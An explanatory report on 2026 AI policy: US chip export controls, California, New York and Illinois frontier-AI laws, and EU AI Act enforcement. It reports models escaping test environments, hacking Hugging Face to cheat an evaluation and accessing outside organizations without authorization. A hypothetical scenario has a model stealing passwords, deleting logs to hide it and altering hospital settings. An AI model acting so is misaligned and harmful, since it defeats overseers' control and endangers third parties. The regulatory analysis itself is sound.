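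Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in data centers elsewhere in Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim rule against this in mid-November. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that the rule requires licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with 90 days for pending or ongoing sales. Parekh describes the requirement more narrowly, as covering data centers that host such chips for Chinese users. Data centers must also investigate who owns their customers, so the invented developer should expect questions about its shareholders if it rents capacity in Malaysia.

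| Destination | US export rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data center in the United States | No export license needed |
| User in China, H200 or weaker chip shipped from the United States | License, reviewed case by case if the exporter meets the conditions |
| User in China, stronger chip such as the B200 | License, presumption of denial |
| Chinese-headquartered company's data center in another country | License, presumption of denial |
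| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | New license requirement, at least for data centers that serve Chinese users |

### Whether chip controls work

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably held. They estimated that its computing capacity was equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

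Even so, a data center of that size could train a frontier model. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, the whole Horinger site could complete the invented developer's run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations in about 40 days, compared with three days at Colossus 2. The shortage limits how many large experiments Chinese laboratories can run and how many customers they can serve more than it limits their ability to train one such model.

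Comparing one site with another is rough, but national figures support the same conclusion. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that China has over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity, compared with 56 in the United States. A shortage of buildings or power therefore cannot explain most of the gap, but a shortage of chips can. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and they find that export controls restrict its most important ways of catching up. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor.

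Supporters of the controls want to preserve this gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Chinese laboratories have also depended on American chips abroad. Parekh, citing The Information, writes that Moonshot mostly accessed Nvidia chips through foreign data centers, that these were vital to training its Kimi K3 model, and that the company has since dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia.

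America's lead over China is much smaller in models than in chips. In October, researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek estimated the lead in models at three to six months, according to Parekh. It is this small partly because Chinese laboratories have rented chips and trained on the output of American models. Both have become harder, so the controls may now have more effect.

Opponents argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called conceding China a "disservice to our country". Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, though it notes that China's chip program began years before the AI boom. The controls probably speed up that program by guaranteeing customers for Huawei.

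For now, however, Huawei cannot meet demand in China and has therefore shelved a global rollout of its AI chips (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). More buyers would not increase its supply of memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, and losing sales to Nvidia would hurt Huawei more once it has chips to spare. Selling H200s to China now would add to the country's computing power right away, but it might not slow Huawei much while Beijing is telling companies to buy Chinese chips.

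## Meeting state disclosure and incident-reporting duties in the United States

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. California's legislature had earlier passed a much stricter bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, which led to the approach that all three states now use.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

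SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and ensure it could fully shut down the model. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill banned release if that risk was unreasonable and required a yearly outside audit. A state board would have had to approve regulations before they took effect, according to the legislative database LegiPlex.

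OpenAI and other large technology companies argued that the bill would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight California members of Congress also intervened. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected in his veto message that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, while smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous.

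The following June, the Governor of California (2025) released the expert report he had commissioned. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote a pending bill, SB 53, around the report's "trust but verify" approach (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. SB 53 kept the vetoed bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the veto changed developers' duties much more than it changed which developers were covered.

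The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that the new law left out the "kill switch" and third-party audits of earlier proposals. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to industry lobbying. At least one late change made the bill stricter, however. In July 2025 the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and by September legislators had lowered the death threshold to 50, according to two analyses by the California State Assembly.

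### What SB 53 requires

The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The developer's model must be able to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. In that incident, the model must also provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

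The invented developer's first task is to publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company:

- sets and tests the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- reduces those risks, and reviews whether it has done enough before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased weights from theft
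- responds to critical safety incidents
- manages risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The framework must also describe how the company draws on recognized standards, governs itself and keeps the framework current. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

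The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Because the company is large, it must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that developers already tend to publish with a model. A staged release to a few paying customers would trigger the duty, but giving outsiders the model mainly to evaluate it would not.

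The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the online portal through which the office receives these summaries and incident reports.

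The statute recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

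A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The first category of incident requires an injury, so a thief could copy the invented developer's weights without creating a duty to report under that category.

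The company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Investigators could therefore check later whether a redaction was justified or only hid an embarrassing result.

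A developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and normally share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

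However, "covered employee" means only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the product team who came across a concealed test result would probably not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility this way. The engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, but would lack SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk.

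Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the statute sets no fine for failing to do so.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's first RAISE Act went further than SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. When Governor Hochul signed it, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement drops the ban. Morrison Foerster describes its safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical to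 California's, but the text published by the New York State Senate differs slightly. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" the topic.

The larger difference is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's contacts and addresses, and a private company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The filing requirement resembles a license, but the statute gives the office no power to refuse a complete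 filing because a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The office can also write rules and require more reporting or publication, including information after an incident, so New York can expand its disclosure duties without new legislation. California's emergency office has no comparable general power. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats some of New York's provisions as a marked departure from California's law.

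Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the state House had passed the bill 110 to 0. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor examines whether a company followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit.

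Illinois's disclosure statement and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, and its framework and audit duties in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. The hypothetical developer would find it simplest to write one framework detailed enough for New York, report every incident by the earliest deadline and prepare for the Illinois audit.

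| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years | Disclosure statement |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to the office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
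| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Each state's attorney general enforces the main penalties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that no one else can enforce the Illinois law. New York's act expressly gives private plaintiffs no right to sue under it.

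### One incident under three deadlines

Suppose the invented developer uses its new model to write software internally. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the model's activity logs. At 4 p.m. on Tuesday, investigators find that the model had copied passwords for other systems and deleted log entries to hide it. Nobody was testing the model for deception. The company's safety committee meets at 10 a.m. on Friday and formally decides that this was a critical safety incident of the fourth kind.

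New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A cautious lawyer would count from Tuesday afternoon, which makes the report due by 4 p.m. on Friday, six hours after the committee meets. Counting from the meeting would move the deadline to Monday morning, but would invite the accusation that the company delayed its decision to gain time.

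For Illinois, the company should meet the same Friday deadline but send its report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, as Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes. California allows 15 days from discovery, so if the company discovered the incident on Tuesday, it has until March 17.

Now suppose that at noon on Wednesday the investigators learn that one of the passwords opens a hospital's control system and that the model has been changing settings there. Patients may be in immediate danger, so the company must alert a suitable authority by noon on Thursday. It must still file its reports with the state offices.

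The initial report can be short. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether internal use was involved, and both let the company amend the report later. Deciding whether the incident qualifies is harder. If the model had copied the passwords without deceiving anyone and had injured no one, the company might have had nothing to report in either state.

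### Rules that the company writes for itself

SB 53 requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, in the words of the California State Assembly, and then to do what they describe. It prescribes no particular safety standard. Suppose the invented developer promises in its framework that, before releasing any new model, it will have an outside laboratory test whether the model can help with biological weapons. If the company skips the test, it violates the law even if the model is harmless. If it also states publicly that the test took place, it commits another violation.

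A vaguer promise is less risky for the company. If the framework said only that the company "may consult outside experts where appropriate", skipping the test would probably break no rule. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less than they actually do. Companies can also change their frameworks, and if they weaken a safeguard, the main consequence is that they have to explain the change to the public.

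These laws cannot stop a dangerous release. If the company's tests found that its model gave expert help with a nerve agent, the company could publish a summary of that result and release the model the same day, unless its own framework prohibited the release. The attorney general could seek a penalty for violating the framework, but the statute does not authorize an order to withdraw the model. A $1 million penalty equals less than five hours of the company's revenue, and New York's $3 million penalty equals about 13 hours. The company might worry more about bad publicity or having its published admission used in a lawsuit.

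*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a federal law that would require safeguards, forbid releases that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and let agencies set and enforce standards. The proposal would restore the central rule of SB 1047, along with the difficulty of deciding which risks are unreasonable.

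### The first year under SB 53

The companies' frameworks were weak when the law took effect. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. SB 53 can require a company to follow its framework but not to improve a weak one.

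An alleged breach came within six weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group read the framework as requiring extra protection at that level against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it. The company said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, and that it had explained this in the report released with the model.

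The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", according to Fortune. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, which is not a finding that OpenAI broke one.

The dispute shows that outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published framework, but the result depends heavily on who interprets the text. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If the case reached court, OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that its reading was correct, or at least that the text did not clearly forbid the release. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would raise such questions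 routinely, even if no watchdog had noticed them. According to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, California's attorney general has planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

Incident reporting is harder to judge because individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized summary annually from January 1, 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later.

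In the most serious known incident of 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported. The statutory definition helps explain why, since three of its categories require injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta chose to disclose similar escapes days later.

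In August OpenAI asked California to close this gap. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established companies from new rivals, although he thought they might also be necessary. OpenAI had made the same objection to state rules in 2025.

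### Whether the laws only codify existing practice

Critics can point to the statute's own finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice" without any law requiring them. The system cards these developers published with new models already contained much of what a transparency report requires. For such a company, compliance in the first year may have meant mostly reorganizing documents and setting up a way to report to the state.

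Defenders reply that developers can end a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient. A large developer in California can no longer legally stop publishing a framework, conceal a material change to it or ignore it while racing to release a model. According to the same finding, some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The law also created duties beyond publication, such as providing confidential summaries of risk from internal use and protecting employees who report violations.

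Companies' shifts in position support the defenders. OpenAI backed SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, then supported the New York and Illinois laws and asked for a stricter version in California. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that some companies now requesting regulation had pushed less than a year earlier to overturn most state AI laws, according to The Next Web. A company that can change its mind about regulation that quickly could also change its mind about a voluntary safeguard. But SB 53 does more to ensure that a framework exists than to preserve its content, since a developer can still weaken a promise if it does so openly.

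*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the law mainly as a way to gather the evidence that legislators need for later rules. The Carnegie Endowment report nevertheless concludes that California needs better evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case supports this conclusion, because the law required no evidence about it even though it was the year's clearest warning.

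California's government has begun to move beyond disclosure. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving the kill switch that he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. In November, the state recommended mandatory baseline standards, independent testing throughout development, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). The state also proposed a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

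Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that on December 1 Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week to support newly drafted bills along these lines. An order can prepare state agencies for the new duties, but developers would not face penalties under the bills unless the legislature passed them.

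## Complying with the EU AI Act and answering an investigation

The American state laws require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, though the framework can be weak. The EU AI Act also requires the developer of a highly capable model to reduce the model's risks, and lets the European Commission take the model off the market. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, so the Act is not a licensing regime.

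### Duties of every provider

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before taking its first European customer.

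According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, these duties have applied to newly released models since August 2, 2025, while providers of older models generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The hypothetical developer's model is new, so it would get no grace period.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The invented developer's model took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the company would also fall under Article 55. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces its four main duties:

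1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

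A systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could spread widely enough to harm the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's list includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). California's narrower definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents with mass casualties or enormous property damage. A model that could manipulate millions of voters might therefore pose a systemic risk in Europe but not a catastrophic one in California.

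### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough or what makes security adequate. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, fills in many of these details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

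A company that signs the safety chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. The framework must define in advance how much of each risk the company will accept. The company then identifies the risks of a particular model, tests for them and compares the results with its limits. Signatories promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Companies choose their own limits under both the chapter and California's law, but California's law does not make them promise to hold back a model that exceeds those limits.

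The signatory must also send the AI Office a report on each model's abilities, test results and safeguards. According to Pistillo, this report must describe how the signatory has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

For serious incidents, the Code sets deadlines for a first report, which run from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

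| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In the invented incident of March 2027, the company's model copied passwords and changed settings in a hospital's control system. Suppose the hospital was in Lyon and the company already sold the model in the EU. Investigators confirmed the password theft on Tuesday afternoon, so the first report would be due by Sunday if the theft counted as a serious breach. If they found on Wednesday that the changed settings had caused serious and irreversible disruption at the hospital, the report would be due on Friday, the same day as the New York report.

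Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta refused. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright chapter an overreach. Meta's complaint has some basis, because the Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and the Act exempts at least some of that work.

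Article 55 lets providers use the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Following that standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that codes of practice create no such presumption, so signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the law. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that its own measures are adequate.

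The practical benefits of signing are greater. Christoph writes that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more numerous and detailed information requests. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. The invented developer would probably save work by signing, because it would otherwise have to design and defend its own method of compliance.

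### From an information request to a fine

The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties since August 2, 2026. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If those do not resolve its concerns, it can use its formal powers.

The first is an information request under Article 91, which lets the Commission demand technical documentation, training data summaries, model reports and other evidence of compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect answers.

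If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. It can also do so after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. The Commission can make these binding and end the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

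The wording of Article 93 leaves a gap for safety. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the clause on complying with the Act mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. A separate clause lets the Commission demand risk reduction, but only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the invented developer did a poor risk assessment, the Commission could fine it, but would probably have to test the model before ordering better safeguards.

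Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. For the invented developer:

maximum fine = 3% × $2 billion = $60 million

That is about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the company would have to commit 60 violations there to risk the same amount. The €15 million figure is the maximum for companies with turnover below €500 million, including a laboratory with no sales yet. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for ignoring an information request or refusing access to a model, but Article 101 applies the same 3 percent limit to both.

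Losing access to the market could cost more than the fine. If a quarter of the hypothetical developer's revenue came from the EU, withdrawing would cost it $60 million in sales in just over six weeks.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

The first test of these powers involves AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. It began in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes the hack as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

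Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission had already confirmed in September that it was questioning some leading developers, but did not name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that officials wanted to know how the laboratories prevented people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they acted on the evaluators' advice. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

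On October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the Scientific Panel more detail. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the questions also covered whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot escape. The panel's experts warned Virkkunen that many such incidents may go unreported and that more capable models tend to stray further from their intended behavior. Five days later Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the questions.

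Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It had asked, among other things, whether the breaches affected any organizations based in the EU. The Commission has not accused either company of violating the Act.

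### Whether the research exemption covers the incidents

The companies' best defense is Article 2(8). As quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents occurred during testing, before the models reached the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

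An agent's escape does not fit the Act's idea of a release either. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a laboratory that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that such an agent had been put into service. He said the drafters had never envisaged agents escaping during tests.

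Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission, because an accidental break-in is hard to describe as such testing. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data and check compliance.

The Commission's best textual argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. If the exemption removed everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have much less effect. The Code supports this reading, since it requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act.

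An anonymous Commission official gave Euronews a broader theory, that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the incident affected some of them. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why regulators should care, but Article 2(8) does not end the exemption when a test causes harm. It requires testing to comply with other applicable law, which suggests that hacking and liability laws should deal with accidents.

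The Commission could also rely on internal use. Pistillo argues that the Act exempts testing before internal deployment but may cover a model once the company starts using it. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a provider's "own use in the Union". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) indicates that an exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. If employees were already using one of the escaped models for ordinary work, its developer would have a weaker claim to the exemption. It could still argue that the work took place in California, outside the Union.

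The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on what happened after the tests. A company that releases a model in the EU must have assessed and reduced the risks from developing it, and an escape during testing is clear evidence of such a risk. The Commission could then ask what the company did about the escape, without claiming authority over the test itself. This approach would not cover a model that the company never released.

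In April 2025, before the incidents, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) described the Act's application to the development phase as uncertain. Both companies also made their disclosures before August 2, 2026, when the Commission's power to impose fines began, so they could argue that it cannot fine them for earlier conduct. The Commission could answer that the duties themselves had already applied for a year.

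If the invented developer had a similar incident and received an information request, refusing to answer on the basis of the research exemption would be risky. It would presumably have other models on the EU market, and refusing could itself lead to a fine. It could answer fully while stating in writing that it disputes that the Act applies to testing. It should mark its trade secrets, which officials must keep confidential, and check that its answers match what it has told California and New York. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to decide in advance who will handle such requests and check the answers for accuracy. If the facts were bad, the company could offer commitments, such as an outside test of its containment, before the Commission demanded something stricter.

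### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act on July 8, 2026, mainly to give companies more time. The European Parliament and Council postponed the principal rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The amendments left Article 2(8) unchanged and did not delay or weaken the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models or the fines. Legislators finished before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the summer's incidents, so the amendments are little guide to how they would treat an escaped agent.

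The amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over products that developers build on their own models. If the invented developer sold a chatbot based on its model, the AI Office could investigate the chatbot directly. Officials could enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They could also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, about $274,000 for this company, until it cooperated. Articles 91 to 93 provide no comparable right to inspect premises when the investigation concerns only the underlying model.

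### Whether the AI Office can do the job

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in spring 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That expertise suits an investigation of escaped agents. But with tens of models expected to pass the 10^25 threshold, the unit would have one or two people for each. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

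Forty specialists can read safety frameworks, question companies and run a few investigations, but they probably cannot test every new frontier model thoroughly. The AI Office therefore depends on the companies' own evidence and on outside help. The Commission plans to use its Scientific Panel and specialized AI safety firms (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, especially in cybersecurity, but the target for having it running is 2027. The July amendments require that the office receive adequate resources but leave the amount to the normal budget process.

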